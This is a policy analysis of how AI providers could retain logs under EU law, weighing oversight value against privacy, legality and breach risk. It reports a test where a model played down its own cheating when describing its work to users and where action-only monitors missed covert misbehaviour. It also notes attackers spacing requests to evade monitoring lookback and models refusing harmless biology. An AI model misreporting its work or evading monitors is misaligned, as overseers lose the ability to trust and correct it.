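If detectives searched safety logs for suspects routinely rather than occasionally, even with a judge's approval, the logs would in practice become a tool for fighting crime, and a court could assess the original duty to keep them on that basis. The government would then have to meet the stricter rules on targeting, which a list of high-risk systems probably could not satisfy.

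Under the amending regulation, information that the AI Office collects using its new powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". On a plain reading, the Office could not pass a company's logs to police investigating a burglary. But the police could still ask the company directly, and Articles 19 and 26(6) contain no similar limit.

The EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing is a better model. Police forces must log who consults or discloses personal data in their automated systems. They may use those logs only to check that the processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to keep the data secure and intact, and in criminal proceedings. A similar list of permitted uses in the AI Act could let a judge release the hospital's log in a murder case while keeping it from employers, insurers and police investigating minor offences.

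## How much oversight does each design preserve?

The *oversight value* of a design is the share of misuse or failures that its logs would allow someone to detect, reconstruct or attribute. An archive of everyone's prompts and outputs has the highest oversight value while the records exist, but if they are deleted after six months, they can't help investigate an incident discovered seven months after it happened. A narrower log kept for two years can therefore help with more cases, if the company keeps the conversations that investigators later need.

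### Six designs compared

The legal prospects in the table are estimates for a law that aims to fight serious crime.

| Design | Detection | Reconstruction | Attribution | Audit | Whose content it holds | Legal prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of all content | Good, if someone searches it | Good for six months | Good for six months | Good | Everyone's | Probably unlawful |
| Metadata for everyone, stored separately | Weak | Weak | Good | Weak | Nobody's | Fair for identities and IP addresses; unsettled for other metadata |
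| Two years of flagged logs | Good for known kinds of misuse | Good for flagged cases | Good for flagged cases | Weak | Flagged users', including many innocent ones | Defensible if companies screen by choice; doubtful if the law makes them |
| Preservation orders alone | None | Good if the order comes in time | Good if the order comes in time | Weak | People connected with an incident | Good |
| Agents' actions only | Good for break-ins, none for chats | Good for what happened, weaker for why | Good if a judge can have the pseudonym matched to a name | Good for the listed actions | Almost nobody's | Fairly good if the list is short |
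| Storage the provider cannot read | Automated checks only | Depends on who holds the keys | Depends on who holds the keys | Depends on who holds the keys | Everyone's, in encrypted or customer-held form | Good as a company's choice; probably unlawful as a duty covering everyone |

Separated metadata can help police identify an account holder, but separating it weakens detection because providers can no longer match the data to link one attacker's accounts.

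Logs of agents' actions have a different weakness, because they can miss evidence that appears in the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its earlier models, summarises tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In one test, the model had opportunities to do something unwanted in secret while completing a legitimate task. Monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable than monitors that read its reasoning. In another, the model often played down or omitted its cheating when it described its work to the user, although it called the same strategies cheating in its reasoning.

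An action log might therefore show that an agent had entered a hospital's server without showing why. Adding the agent's reasoning would help, but it tends to repeat parts of the user's instructions and files, so the log would hold much more content. A law could limit this by requiring companies to keep the reasoning only from sessions in which the agent took a listed risky action.

### When the customer holds the evidence

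The value of storage that the provider cannot read depends mostly on who is misusing the system. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards check for stolen login details, among other signs of misuse, and send alerts to the customer. If a thief is using a bank's account, the bank has a strong reason to open its logs and investigate. But if criminals have set up a company to run attacks, the alert goes to them, and they may also control the storage.

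OpenAI's design leaves the provider with slightly more oversight, because OpenAI can use the limited alerts it receives to decide whether to act against an account. The customer decides whether to share the text behind an alert, for example to support an appeal. Both companies restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, which should keep out some criminals but does not help if an approved customer is the offender.

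Attackers could also try to evade the monitoring by spacing out their requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic does not say how far back its automated checks look. If they looked back 30 days, an attacker who sent one suspicious request every two months would look new each time.

Private consumer chats preserve even less oversight. Christakis observes that a provider cannot step in to prevent harm if it cannot see the conversation. A company offering such a mode could not have noticed the messages for which OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter, unless the sealed software itself checked for threats.

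### A numerical example

The numbers in this example are invented. A service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 200 of them misuse it over two years. A classifier flags 70% of those 200 and mistakenly flags 0.5% of the rest. Of the misuse cases, 40% surface within 30 days, 35% between one and six months, and 25% between six months and two years. The classifier is equally likely to flag a case whether it surfaces early or late. An investigator recovers a case if its conversations still exist when it surfaces.

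| When the case surfaces | Cases | Six months of all content | Two years of flagged logs | Flagged logs plus the provider's own 30-day logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 80 | 80 | 56 | 80 |
| One to six months | 70 | 70 | 49 | 49 |
| Six months to two years | 50 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Total recovered | 200 | 150 | 140 | 164 |

Blanket storage recovers slightly more cases than flagged logs alone, but it holds the content of all 1,000,000 accounts. The flagged store holds the content of 5,139 accounts, of which 140 are real cases and 4,999 were flagged by mistake. If the provider also keeps its ordinary 30-day logs, the combination recovers 164 cases. Compared with blanket storage, it loses 21 of the cases that surface between one and six months and gains 35 that surface later.

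The result depends on how many cases the classifier catches. Let c be that share. The 30-day logs recover 40% of cases whether or not the classifier flagged them, and the flagged store adds a share c of the other 60%. The combined design recovers more than blanket storage if:

0.40 + 0.60c > 0.75

This is true when c is greater than 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or about 58%. Without the 30-day logs, the classifier would have to catch more than 75%.

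The combined design still involves mass storage, because its 30-day logs also cover everyone, but it shortens the storage from six months to one. A legislature could count on those logs, and on preservation orders, only while providers chose to keep the logs. With 30-day logs and an instant order, police could save the evidence in 80 cases. If each order took 15 days and cases came to light evenly over the first month, they could save it in about 40.

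### How the result changes

| Change to the example | Six months of all content | Combined design | Share the classifier must catch to beat blanket storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 164 | 58% |
| Classifier catches only 50% | 150 | 140 | 58% |
| Provider keeps no ordinary logs | 150 | 140 | 75% |
| Faster discovery: 60%, 35% and 5% in the three periods | 190 | 176 | 88% |
| Slower discovery: 20%, 30% and 50% | 100 | 152 | 38% |
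| Flagged logs last six months instead of two years | 150 | 129 | Cannot beat it |

The last row shows that flagged logs have an advantage only because they are kept longer. If a legislature shortened both periods to six months, the design would recover fewer cases than blanket storage but still store far less.

The example also favors the classifier by assuming that it flags cases at the same rate however long they take to surface. Obvious misuse is probably easier to flag and quicker to surface, while careful attackers escape both the classifier and their victims' notice. If the classifier flagged 90% of the cases that surface within 30 days, 60% of the next group and 52% of the last, it would still catch 70% overall. But the combined design would recover only 148 cases, just below the blanket total, because many of the flagged cases would already be covered by the 30-day logs.

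EFF's *Submission to the European Commission's Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025) reports that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office concluded that keeping IP addresses for seven days, as many providers do, was enough to solve about three quarters of relevant cases. If AI misuse came to light as quickly as those crimes, ordinary 30-day logs alone would recover at least 150 of the 200 cases. But the German finding concerned child sexual abuse, and some break-ins by AI agents have taken months to discover.

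### How accurate are the classifiers?

Nobody knows how many misusing accounts real classifiers miss, so published figures do not establish whether the classifiers catch more than 58% of these accounts. Researchers instead test classifiers on examples whose correct labels they already know.

Results for the most dangerous requests are encouraging. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 describes six new tasks that stand in for building novel biological threats. When red-teamers, testers who act as attackers, attempted these tasks, OpenAI's safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI calls this an early result and is still adding scenarios.

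Less clear-cut cases are harder to detect. OpenAI's classifier caught 20 of 21 severe incidents in a test on harmful actions by GPT-5.5 itself, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5*. When the company widened the test to 63 borderline incidents, the rate fell to 69%. With only 21 severe incidents in the test, the true detection rate for those could also be below 80%. The figures are only a rough guide to the example because they cover failures by the model, not misuse by customers.

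OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports much lower accuracy for classifiers tested on several content policies at once. OpenAI's internal classifier was right 52.2% of the time, and the larger of two openly released versions 46.3%. But the test counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference labels for every policy, so a classifier that correctly recognised fraud but wrongly added harassment would fail, even though it would have kept the right conversation.

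Companies can also report very different figures for the same system, depending on what they count as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a system that protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in their tools. In a single run, the system caught 94.77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.70% of harmless records under one definition of a flag, but 0.80% and 1.51% under another. A law that requires companies to store flagged logs would therefore have to specify which classifier responses trigger storage, or a company could comply while storing almost nothing.

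Refusals would be a poor trigger for retaining conversations. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models genetic sequences to screen. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins. A company that kept only the conversations its model refused would store a lot of harmless biology if it used Sonnet 5 and miss real hazards if it used Haiku 4.5.

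The timing of a flag also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work to test whether each monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. All the monitors did badly when the attacker had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and conventional accuracy scores did not show this. A late alarm is less damaging if the company still has the previous month's records and can save them. A company that starts recording only at the alarm may miss the beginning of the attack.

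### How many innocent people would a classifier flag?

The lowest published false alarm rate comes from a system that blocks attempts to get round a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

According to the United Nations University article *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the system's first check uses little computing power and flags about 5.5% of exchanges, which a stronger classifier then examines. If a law required long storage for every exchange flagged by the first check, instead of only those flagged in the final decision, companies would keep about 110 times as many exchanges.

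The 0.05% risk of a false alarm applies to each exchange, and people use a chatbot many times. If the risk is independent for each exchange, someone with 100 exchanges has a 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of at least one false alarm. In the invented example, that would put about 49,000 innocent accounts in the flagged store instead of 4,999. At the first-stage rate of 5.5%, more than 99% of users with 100 exchanges would trigger at least one flag, and the targeted log would cover nearly everyone. The number of people affected should be lower than this calculation suggests, because real false alarms cluster among certain users, such as a crime novelist who may set off dozens.

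Adding criteria also flags more innocent people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) illustrates this with census data on 30,162 people, all treated as innocent. Its hypothetical screening system checks 15 attributes and flags anyone who matches enough of them. One attribute is being aged 35 to 55, which applies to 46% of the people, so a threshold of one match would flag at least that many. AI misuse classifiers are more selective, but their false flags also add up. Five independent classifiers that each wrongly flagged 0.5% of accounts would together wrongly flag about 2.5%, or 25,000 out of a million.

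A company can reduce the intrusion by keeping only the flagged conversation instead of the whole account, but it then risks losing the rest of an attack spread over several sessions.

### What flagged logs miss

A classifier is least useful against methods that its designers have not seen. If it caught none of the cases that used a new trick, the combined design would recover only the 40% that surfaced within 30 days, compared with 75% for blanket storage. Blanket storage would also let a company that learned of the trick in November search back to May for earlier uses of it, although that search would examine everyone's conversations and raise the legal objections to mass scanning.

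Flagged logs also miss harm when each conversation looks normal. A chatbot might advise women to ask for lower salaries than men, or recommend slightly wrong doses to patients with a rare condition. Each answer would look polite and plausible, and users might never complain. Investigators would learn almost nothing about either problem from two years of conversations flagged for fraud and cyberattacks.

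As with hiring tools, auditors can find some of these failures with made-up inputs. OpenAI tests for stereotyping with more than 600 prompts in which the user gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley. A grading model checks the answers for harmful differences. OpenAI chose prompts far more likely to produce bias than those users normally write, so the test is good at finding stereotypes but a poor measure of how often users encounter them. It also covers only the differences the testers thought to look for.

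### Would random samples fill the gap?

A random sample of real conversations would help find common failures that nobody has flagged. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a sample of 10,000 answers should contain about ten.

Detecting small differences between groups requires much larger samples. If the chatbot encouraged 60% of men and 58% of women to ask for a higher salary, an auditor would need about 5,000 people of each sex to be reasonably sure that the gap was not due to chance. The auditor would also have to know or infer each user's sex, which many logs do not record.

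Samples are much worse for investigating particular incidents. If the provider in the example kept all the content of a random 1% of accounts, it would hold 10,000 people's conversations but only about two of the 200 accounts involved in misuse. If a hospital reported a break-in, there would be a 1% chance that the sample included the attacker's account. Sampling conversations instead of accounts would reveal less about each person but make patterns harder to see. If the evidence of an attack lay in two conversations, a 1% sample would have a one in 10,000 chance of containing both.

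A sample of real traffic may give auditors a more natural picture of a model's behaviour than invented prompts do. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* offers some indirect evidence for this. It tests a new model on tasks that represent ordinary use of ChatGPT and of the company's internal coding agent. In these simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never reasoned about how someone might be testing or grading it, but it did so much more often in some artificial tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks. The finding does not show how many failures a sample of real traffic would catch.

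A compulsory random sample would be hard to defend as a crime-fighting measure, because conversations would be chosen without regard to the link with serious crime that the CJEU requires. The government would do better to justify it as product supervision, which doesn't require names or account numbers, so the company could remove them. Identifying details in the text would still be a problem, but in 10,000 conversations instead of billions.

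### The cost of a breach

Any stored conversation can also leak. Christakis lists open databases, faulty sharing features, trackers and exposed login details among the ways chatbot conversations have become public or could have. He notes that breach-reporting laws do not address how much data companies should keep in the first place.

The invented example allows a rough comparison, with one account's content for one month as the unit. Blanket storage for six months holds six million units at any time. The combined design holds one million in the 30-day logs, plus at most about 123,000 if the company keeps everything from each flagged account for two years. If a thief had a 1% chance each year of copying the whole store, the expected annual loss would be 60,000 units under blanket storage and about 11,000 under the combined design. The gap might be wider in practice, because a larger store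 is a more attractive target.

Some units would do more harm than others if stolen, and counting them does not capture this. A stolen flagged log reveals both what someone wrote and that a company suspected them of something. In the example, 97% of the people in the flagged store would be innocent, but a blackmailer could still threaten to tell their employers that an AI company had flagged them for planning an attack. The flagged store therefore needs stronger protection than ordinary logs, even though it is much smaller.

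Employees and officials with legitimate access can cause harm too. EFF cites an Irish police officer who used the country's phone retention system to obtain an ex-partner's records. Customer-held storage changes this risk but doesn't remove it, because the customer's own staff would review the alerts. An employee who asked a work chatbot about depression might rather have a mistaken flag seen by a stranger at the AI company than by a colleague. A thief would have to break into many companies to collect what a single AI provider now holds, but some of those companies will have weaker security.

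Companies can reduce the damage from a breach by deleting flagged text years before they delete its safety scores, as Anthropic's retention limits allow. Someone who stole a four-year-old record would then learn that a classifier had flagged the account, but not what the user had written. Deleting the text early also reduces oversight, because an investigator who opened the same record couldn't read it either.
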